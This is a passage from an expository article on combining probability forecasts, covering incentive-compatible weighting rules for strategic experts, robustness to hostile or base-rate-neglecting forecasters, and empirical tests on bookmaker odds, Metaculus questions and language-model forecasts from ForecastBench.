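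A single prize for the best score creates an even stronger incentive to misreport. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice correctly says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice cannot win, because Bob has the best score if the event happens and Charlie has the best score if it does not. If she said 0% or 100%, she would win half the time. The winner of a 2017 basketball-forecasting contest on the data-science platform Kaggle admitted skewing his forecasts.

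### Making honesty the best policy

Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider experts who want to maximize their weight before rescaling. If the aggregator multiplies weights by some function of the report and the outcome, experts do best by reporting honestly exactly when that function is a proper score, the counterpart of a proper loss. The factor 1 − η × (Brier loss) is a proper score, and under it groups of experts cannot raise their combined expected weight by colluding. The exponential factor is not, and under log loss with η = 1 it rewards claims of certainty, as does the payment rule in Neyman's example of sun, cloud and rain.

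Misreporting is harder to prevent under absolute loss. An expert who believes 49% does best by saying 0%, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm has vanishing regret against the experts' true beliefs. Any proper score favours an expert who always says 50% over one who is always certain but alternates between right and wrong, although both have the same absolute loss. An adversary can use this difference to make an algorithm give weight to the wrong expert.

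Freeman and colleagues object that doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence, so experts should care about their share. Their Weighted-Score Update uses

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (expert's loss − weighted average loss))

This works like a betting pool in which every expert stakes a fraction η of their weight. The new weights sum to one without rescaling, which would distort the incentives, and each expert's new weight falls linearly as their own loss rises. Under any bounded proper loss, experts therefore maximize their expected weight in the next round by reporting honestly. In the example with ten experts and η = 0.5, the tenth expert's expected weight is 11.1% if they report their true belief of 50% and 10.3% if they report 93%.

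With η = √(ln N / T), the regret is at most 2√(T ln N). This is the usual order for bounded losses, but when experts are honest, Brier loss allows regret that stays constant as T grows. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a rule that gives experts reason to report honestly could do better under Brier loss. In their tests on the football forecasts, the rule did about as well as the standard multiplicative update and worse than exponential weights. Every rule received the same recorded forecasts, so the tests could not show whether better incentives improve people's reports.

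The Weighted-Score Update does not guarantee honesty from experts who care about later rounds, though the possible gains from misreporting were tiny in Freeman and colleagues' examples. Frongillo and colleagues showed that exponential weights with a low learning rate η nearly solve this problem, because an expert's chance of selection is then almost linear in their Brier loss. For η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the expert's belief is worse for the expert than some other report, whatever the other experts do. Even with the remaining dishonesty, the aggregator's regret against the best expert's true beliefs is at most 2√(10 T ln N).

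*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first no-regret rule that makes exact honesty optimal for far-sighted experts. Before each forecast, the aggregator holds a fresh lottery for every past event. Each lottery draws one expert at random and gives them a penalty point with probability 1/2 + (loss)/4. The aggregator then follows the expert with the fewest points. Each report affects only the lotteries for its own event, where honesty minimizes the expert's expected chance of a penalty. The proof assumes that experts believe the rounds are independent.

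The table compares the bounds under Brier loss for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. Always forecasting 50% would lose 2,500.

| Rule | What experts may care about | Honesty | Regret bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Algorithm | accuracy only | assumed | (ln N)/2 | 1.15 |
| Weighted-Score Update | weight in the next round | exact | 2√(T ln N) | 303 |
| Slow exponential weights | selection in any later rounds | within 1.9 points | 2√(10 T ln N) | 960 |
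| Repeated lottery | selection in any later rounds | exact | order √(TN) ln T | about 2,900, ignoring constants |

Komiyama and colleagues think the ln T factor comes from their proof technique, but suspect that √(TN) is unavoidable for exact honesty. The lottery uses only one expert's loss per event, and giving every expert an independent chance of a penalty for the same event would remove the incentive to be honest.

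Ensuring honesty also adds more regret when the aggregator can consult only one expert per round. Freeman and colleagues' rule for this case has regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for honest experts. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, constructed losses on which the rule's regret reaches this order, so a better analysis of the rule cannot remove the gap. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, study the case where the aggregator picks several experts in each round.

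For prize contests, Frongillo and colleagues propose drawing the winner at random with exponential weights, but their guarantee needs far more events than contests have. The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. With that many forecasters, their bound requires about 182,000 events to have a 90% chance of selecting someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best.

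### Forecasters who neglect the base rate

Experts can also be honest and wrong in a systematic way. Suppose 15% of people have a disease and a test is right 80% of the time. After a positive result the probability of disease is 41%, but many people answer 80%, because they ignore how rare the disease is. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, describe such experts with a number λ between 0 and 1. If L_0 is the log odds of the prior and e_i the expert's evidence, the log odds of the report are

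L_i = λL_0 + e_i

A Bayesian has λ = 1, and someone who ignores the base rate has λ = 0. For two experts with conditionally independent evidence, the fully informed log odds are

L_0 + e_1 + e_2 = L_1 + L_2 + (1 − 2λ)L_0

At λ = 1/2 the last term disappears. If two doctors of this kind each see a separate positive test, both say 63%. Adding their log odds gives 74%, which is exactly right, and the aggregator doesn't need to know how common the disease is. Two Bayesian experts are each more accurate than these doctors, but their reports are harder to combine because together they count the prior twice, and no one-round rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225.

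A rule designed for Bayesian experts can do badly with other experts. The average-prior rule has a maximum regret of 0.026 for Bayesians but at least 0.051 for some other value of λ. Kong and colleagues suggest subtracting only 0.4 times the log odds of the average report from L_1 + L_2. This keeps the worst-case regret within about 0.013 of the best possible for every λ, provided both experts have the same λ.

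Their study of human forecasters gives the model limited support. About 57% of predictions lay outside the range between complete base-rate neglect and Bayes' rule, and about 19% repeated the base rate, which is the opposite mistake. Over the whole sample, a simple average had the lowest loss. Rules designed for base-rate neglect beat it only on the predictions that fitted the model.

With a long record, an aggregator who knows each round's prior doesn't need to know λ. The formula is linear in L_1, L_2 and L_0, so the aggregator can add L_0 to the inputs of a logistic regression and learn the weight on L_0 from the record.

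### Hostile experts

Suppose five honest experts say 30% and a saboteur says 99.99%. The common rules respond very differently.

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average after dropping the highest and lowest report | 30.0% |
| Simple average | 41.7% |
| Equal-weight logarithmic pool | 69.6% |
| Sum of log odds, prior 1/2 | 99.3% |

The truncated mean drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that it is the best one-round rule under absolute loss when up to k of the n experts are hostile. In their setting, each expert says only "high" or "low". The honest experts are equally accurate, though their evidence may be correlated in any way. The hostile ones know the outcome and everyone's reports, and can collude. If seven of ten experts say "high" and two may be hostile, the rule forecasts 5/6, because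 five of the six remaining reports are "high". Under squared loss, the best forecast is constant up to k "high" reports, rises linearly from k to n − k, and is constant after that.

These results hold when the share of hostile experts is small enough, and the regret depends on that share, not on the number of experts. Guo and Kong also find that a small hostile group can do serious damage when experts can give a wider range of reports, such as probabilities.

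An aggregator that has the experts' track records can limit the harm from saboteurs much more effectively. Adding 90 saboteurs to ten honest experts raises the Aggregating Algorithm's bound on total regret under Brier loss from 1.15 to 2.30, however long the saboteurs forecast well first. Now suppose there are two experts, one who always gives the actual outcome 99% and one who always gives it 1%. Over 1,000 rounds, the Aggregating Algorithm loses at most 0.45, while the one-round log-odds formula forecasts 50% every time and loses 250. The formula's guarantee allows an excess loss of only 22.6 over those rounds, but it assumes independent Bayesian experts.

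### Which guarantees survive

The best-expert guarantee concerns only the experts' reports, so if all the experts exaggerate, the aggregator is guaranteed only to match the expert whose exaggerated reports were most accurate. The table shows how drift, skipped questions and misreporting affect the main guarantees.

| Benchmark or method | If experts change over time | If reports are distorted or hostile |
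|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | holds, but may be a low standard | holds for the reports as given |
| Best recalibrated expert | holds, but is weaker if "70%" changes its meaning | holds, and corrects consistent distortions |
| Best linear pool | holds for fixed weights | holds for the reports as given |
| Best logarithmic pool, weights set in advance | holds while experts stay roughly calibrated | can fail after one extreme report |
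| Fully informed forecast | can fail if the experts' sources change | can fail |
| One-round rules for Bayesian experts | unaffected, since they use no record | can fail |
| Calibration without outcomes | can fail if the profiles' frequencies change | can fail |

Recalibration corrects the wet bias if the true chance of rain is always 5% when the forecaster says 25%. But if the forecaster says 25% equally often on days with a 5% chance and days with a 25% chance, the best single replacement for that report is 15%. The average Brier loss is then 0.1275, compared with 0.1175 for honest reports, and relabelling that forecaster's reports cannot remove the difference.

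## Whether learned weights beat simple averages on real forecasts

An aggregator can avoid learning weights by taking a simple average, which needs no record of the experts' past performance. Regret bounds limit how much the aggregator can lose by learning weights, but only tests on real forecasts can show how much it would gain.

### Bookmakers' odds on football and tennis

Vovk and Zhdanov ran the Aggregating Algorithm on two sets of bookmakers' odds, taking the matches in date order. The football data cover 6,473 English league matches from three seasons, with eight bookmakers and three possible results. The tennis data cover 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with four bookmakers.

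Odds have to be converted into probabilities. A bookmaker who pays 1.80 per unit staked on one player and 2.00 on the other implies chances of 55.6% and 50%. These add up to more than 100% because they include the bookmaker's margin. Vovk and Zhdanov rescaled such chances to add up to 100%, which here gives 52.6% and 47.4%.

The table shows the largest amount by which each rule's total Brier loss ever exceeded that of the best bookmaker up to that point. The football figures add the squared errors for all three possible results.

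| Rule | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Algorithm | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| Its guaranteed maximum | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Weighted average with the same learning rate | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Copying the bookmaker with the best record so far | 2.80 | 0.78 |
| Simple average | 2.54 | 1.90 |
| Bayesian mixture, designed for log loss | 1.06 | 2.33 |

The algorithm's largest shortfall against the best bookmaker was close to its bound in tennis and a little over half its bound in football. These figures show that the algorithm was never far behind the best bookmaker, but not whether it finished ahead.

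The algorithm was ahead of the simple average for at least part of the time. When the simple average was 1.90 behind the best tennis bookmaker, the algorithm was at most 0.60 behind, so it led the simple average by about 1.3 or more. The same reasoning gives a lead of about 1.4 in football. These leads are tiny for the number of matches, since 1.3 over 10,087 matches is 0.00013 per match. Competing bookmakers tend to quote similar odds, which leaves little for weights to improve.

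The ranking of the rules also differed between the two sports. The Bayesian mixture did best in football and worst in tennis, so a comparison on one data set is weak evidence about which rule to use on another.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have long found that simple averages of forecasts do about as well as averages with weights estimated from past errors. Bates and Granger proposed estimating such weights in 1969, but Clemen's 1989 literature review reported that simple combinations often worked well by comparison. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The usual explanation, which Smith and Wallis set out in 2009, is that the best weights would beat equal weights, but the aggregator has to estimate them, and estimation error cancels the gain.

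Suppose two experts have average Brier losses of 0.16 and 0.18, and their errors average zero and have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights, about 0.65 and 0.35, give a loss of 0.1514, while equal weights give 0.1529. The difference is only 0.0015 because the loss changes very little near the best weights.

An aggregator who estimates the weights by regression from T past rounds adds roughly

(N − 1) × (loss of the best pool)/T

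to the expected loss of the next forecast, since N weights that sum to one leave N − 1 to estimate. For the two experts, this is 0.151/T, so the estimated weights become better than equal ones after about 104 rounds. With ten experts and the same possible gain, it would take about 930. A quarterly forecast of economic growth needs 26 years to provide 104 rounds and more than two centuries to provide 930, and the experts would not stay the same for that long.

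Estimated weights overtake equal weights sooner if the experts differ a lot. With losses of 0.10 and 0.20 and a correlation of 0.5, the loss from equal weights is 0.016 higher than from the best weights, and estimated weights do better than equal ones within about ten rounds. Equal weights are therefore hard to beat when the record is short and there are many experts of similar accuracy.

### One parameter for 1,300 forecasters

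Forecasting tournaments can have far too few outcomes to estimate a separate weight for each forecaster. In 2014, Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested combination rules on about 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical questions. Their logit model has one main parameter, a, which multiplies the average log odds and makes the combined forecast more extreme when it is above 1. This rule had the lowest Brier loss of those tested. The plain average of log odds, with a = 1, also beat the average probability and the median, though some more complicated methods did better than it did.

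Even one parameter was hard to estimate. The best values of a ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. If the average log odds correspond to 70%, a = 1.16 gives a forecast of 73% and a = 3.92 gives 97%.

### Probabilities or log odds

Forecasters still disagree about whether to average probabilities or log odds when no track records are available. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for probabilities, and most of the replies are in the discussion below it.

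One argument against averaging log odds is that the resulting probabilities can be inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three events A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%, while averaging probabilities gives each a third. Defenders of log odds reply that the aggregator can rescale the results, but then the forecast for A rises from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone also asked about B and C. The objection is weaker for a single yes-or-no event, because averaging log odds always gives "yes" and "no" probabilities that add up to 100%.

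A further argument for averaging probabilities is that it gives exactly the right forecast when one expert has all the relevant information, the others add nothing, and the aggregator cannot tell which expert is informed, even after seeing the reports. These conditions fit a first encounter with unknown experts well, but they fit a long record poorly, because the record would reveal the informed expert.

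The two sides also disagree about extreme reports. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the average probability is about one in 100. Averaging log odds gives about one in 20 million, which is much more sensible. In another example, ten people estimate your chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up, found that every variant of the Covid virus contains it, and says one in ten. Averaging log odds again gives about one in 20 million, far below the estimate of the only informed person. No rule that uses only the reports can get both cases right, because the reports are identical.

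One participant in the discussion simulated experts who looked at the same developing evidence at different random times. All the experts were calibrated, and the last to look knew everything the others knew. Averaging log odds did better over a wide range of settings, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who looked later. The optimal one-round rule for two experts, when one knows strictly more than the other, also gives extra weight to reports near 0 or 1.

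Data from Metaculus favor log odds. The next table gives average losses on 899 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by the end of 2021. "Recent" means that a fixed formula gives newer forecasts more weight.

| Rule | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Average log odds | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Average probability, recent | 0.122 | 0.392 |
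| Median, recent | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average log odds, recent | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average probability, recent, extremized | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Average log odds, recent, extremized | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Average log odds, recent, moved away from the base rate | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Always forecasting the base rate, 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

Averaging log odds lowers the Brier loss by 0.006 to 0.008 compared with averaging probabilities. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowers it by about twice as much. Extremizing both averages shrinks the difference in their losses to 0.001. The advantage of log odds on these questions therefore seems to come mostly from making the forecast more extreme, which the average of a large crowd needs anyway.

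The last combination rule in the table multiplies the distance between the average log odds and the log odds of the base rate by Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor, which is close to 1.73 for large groups. The base rate is 36%, so the rule raises an average of 50% to 60%. The result is encouraging, but nobody knew the base rate until the questions had resolved. The factors of 1.55 and 1.60 in the two extremized rows also come from the same questions. In a similar analysis of 847 Metaculus questions, multiplying the log odds by 2.5 raised the log loss from 0.370 to 0.386, although it slightly lowered the Brier loss.

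Metaculus also publishes its own combined forecast, which takes account of forecasters' track records. Its Brier loss was 0.111 on the 774 questions for which it was available, lower than the losses of the unextremized averages. It lost its advantage on the more recent questions.

### Pairs of language models

The largest recent comparison uses forecasts from language models instead of people. Peng and colleagues took forecasts dated July 2024 to June 2026 from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects unresolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and data series. It scores the models once the answers are known. Some questions combine two events and contain several yes-or-no subquestions, such as whether two cities will both get rain.

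The models did not all answer the same questions, so Peng and colleagues formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models from a total of 70. All the models in a group had answered at least 1,000 of the same subquestions. The study then had four steps.

1. Split each group's subquestions at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Find the model with the lowest Brier loss on the test half. This is the group's benchmark.
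3. Form every possible pair from the other models, which gives 1,121 pairs over the 16 groups.
4. Fit each pair's weights on the training half, and compare the combined forecast with the benchmark on the test half.

The learned linear pool is w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2, capped at 1. The learned log-odds pool applies weights to the log odds in the same way. Both use nonnegative weights that need not sum to one. Peng and colleagues also tested fixed rules, including four from the literature on one-round guarantees.

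| Rule | Pairs that match or beat the group's best model | Pairs that do at least as well as both members | Groups with at least one pair that matches or beats the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 95.7% | 11 of 16 |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 91.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Simple average | 6.2% | 65.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Average log odds | 4.6% | 61.5% | 8 of 16 |
| More weight on reports near 0 or 1 | 4.3% | 58.7% | 10 of 16 |
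| Harmonic mean | 4.1% | 58.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Log-odds formula, α = 0.56 | 3.9% | 54.0% | 9 of 16 |
| Average prior | 3.6% | 53.5% | 5 of 16 |
| Average prior, adjusted | 3.2% | 55.5% | 6 of 16 |

On the same pairs, the linear pool with learned weights clearly did better than the simple average, with a lower loss 85% of the time. The theory of estimation error predicts this. With 500 or more training subquestions and a loss of about 0.15, estimating two weights adds at most about 0.0006 to the loss, much less than the 0.027 by which the best pair in one group beat the benchmark.

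Adding more models made little further difference. With three models in the pool, 12 of the 16 groups had a combination that matched or beat the best model, and with four or five the number was 11 again.

The robust rules did no better than the simple average on most measures. Their guarantees assume two calibrated experts, usually with conditionally independent evidence, and language models are unlikely to meet either condition. Averaging probabilities also did slightly better than averaging log odds, the reverse of the result for Metaculus crowds. This may be because a pair of models is often overconfident, and the more extreme forecast from averaging log odds is then less accurate.

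### How much of the gain comes from rescaling

The learned linear pool's weights need not sum to one, so unlike a simple average, it can lower every forecast by the same proportion. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a weight of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with a weight of 0.23. When both models forecast 100%, this pool forecasts 68%. The pool's loss was 0.152, compared with 0.180 for the best single model, Claude 3 Opus, and the pair cost a third as much per input token as Opus.

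The published weights suggest that rescaling matters a great deal. In nine groups, the weights of the best linear pair sum to between 0.66 and 0.80, and eight of these pairs beat the benchmark. In the other seven groups, the weights sum to between 0.99 and 1.06, and only three pairs beat the benchmark. These seven groups consist mostly of newer models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seem to need less correction.

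The clearest case comes from a separate analysis of finance questions. In one group, the best pair had a weight of 0.54 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero on its partner, so its forecasts were just Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplied by 0.54. Their loss was 0.201, while the group's best unscaled model had a loss of 0.247, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The learned log-odds pool could not make this correction, because small weights on log odds move a forecast towards 50% instead of towards zero. Its best pair in that group had a loss of 0.246.

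Across all nine finance groups, 82% of pairs combined with the learned linear pool matched or beat the best model. In politics, where the best models had much lower losses, 22% did.

Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by recalibrating each weaker model separately, fitting a slope and intercept to its log odds on the training half. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the benchmark in seven of the 16 groups, compared with 11 for the best linear pair. It did at least as well as that pair in only two groups. Combining models therefore seems to add something beyond recalibration.

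However, the control is not quite a fair match. Peng and colleagues fitted the recalibration by log loss but the pools by Brier loss, which they also used to score the test half. They then picked the best of 190 recalibrated models (counting each model once for every group it belongs to) and the best of 1,121 pairs, so the pairs had more chances to score well by luck. They also left the benchmark unrecalibrated. A stricter test would compare the learned pool with a recalibrated simple average of the same two models, and with a recalibrated version of the strongest model.

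### Choosing the winners on the test questions

Choosing the benchmark for its low test loss makes it harder to beat, because the best of as many as 18 models was probably somewhat lucky. Choosing the best pair by its test loss has the opposite effect. This doesn't affect the 28.1% figure, which counts every pair, but it does affect the count of 11 groups. An aggregator who had to pick a pair in advance could expect less than that count suggests.

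Some of the differences are also small. In one group, the best log-odds pair had a loss of 0.118 and GPT-5 Mini had a loss of 0.120, a difference well within GPT-5 Mini's margin of error of 0.012.

A more serious limitation is that the split is random, not chronological. A real aggregator has to learn from old questions and forecast new ones, perhaps after the models' biases or the base rate has changed. Here the training half contains outcomes from the same period as the test half and can include subquestions of the question being tested. The analysis of finance and politics at least kept each question's subquestions together.

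The pattern still held when Peng and colleagues required 4,000 shared subquestions instead of 1,000. In the nine groups that remained, the learned linear pool matched or beat the best model for 67% of the 97 pairs, compared with 12% for the simple average. But the best linear pair's weights sum to less than 0.8 in every group, so rescaling may again explain part of the difference.

### Fifteen language models and five weather models

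In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) also found an advantage for learned rules when combining probability forecasts from 15 language models. Logistic regression and a neural network both beat every individual model and the classical pools. A search for simple formulas suggested that disagreement among the models was an important source of the gain. Unlike a pool with fixed weights, these learned rules can respond differently when the models disagree.

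Douven also checked for contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the answers. Contamination is a particular danger for learned weights because, unlike the equal weights of a simple average, they depend on past accuracy. A model trained on the outcomes of old questions will appear to forecast them very well and get a high weight that its accuracy on new questions won't justify.

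*AdaWeather* provides a stronger test of learning over time, though its forecasts are of temperature rather than yes-or-no events. Five forecasting systems predicted temperatures across India up to three days ahead in 2024 and 2025, and the online rules updated their weights as observations came in. The measure is the continuous ranked probability score (lower is better), which adds up the Brier losses for the events "the temperature is at most z" over every threshold z.

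| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.699 |
| Best single system | 0.583 |
| Neural network trained on 2019–2022 | 0.541 |
| Aggregating Algorithm | 0.537 |
| Online average over all linear pools | 0.515 |
| The same, with the neural network as a sixth expert | 0.503 |

Equal weights did much worse than the best single system because they gave 60% of the weight to three systems with scores above 1, nearly twice that of the best. The online average over all linear pools also beat the Aggregating Algorithm, as expected when a mixture is better than any of its members. The study covers only one variable in one region, but it suggests that the economists' finding does not carry over to cases where experts differ greatly in quality and there are thousands of observations to learn weights from.

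### Worst-case theorems and ordinary data

Data can show how much worse the worst case is than an ordinary one, though they cannot refute a bound that holds for every sequence. In the earlier example with losses of 0.16 and 0.18, the best weights reduce the loss by 0.0015 per round compared with equal weights. The bound on the added loss from learning a linear pool of two experts, 2 ln(T + 1), guarantees a net gain only after about 13,000 rounds. If the estimation error is of the ordinary size, the total reduction exceeds the total added loss after roughly 740 rounds, so an aggregator who looked only at the bound would keep equal weights far too long.

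For some real problems, the bounds are very loose. ForecastBench's 22,162 subquestions came in 30 rounds, or about 740 at a time. Even if every outcome arrived before the next round, running a separate copy of the Aggregating Algorithm for each place in the batch would guarantee only that the excess loss for a group of 18 models is at most 0.048 per forecast. That is large compared with the best models' own loss, which was between about 0.12 and 0.18. Batches need not add this much loss in practice. Vovk and Zhdanov's results looked the same when they did not update the weights during matches played at the same time.

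The robust rules' guarantees are harder to test, because they limit the distance between the combined forecast and the fully informed forecast, which nobody can observe for a real political or financial question. Peng and colleagues' results therefore do not contradict the theorems, but they cast doubt on the assumptions. If multiplying a model's forecasts by 0.54 greatly reduces its loss, the model was not calibrated, and a guarantee for calibrated experts does not apply to it.
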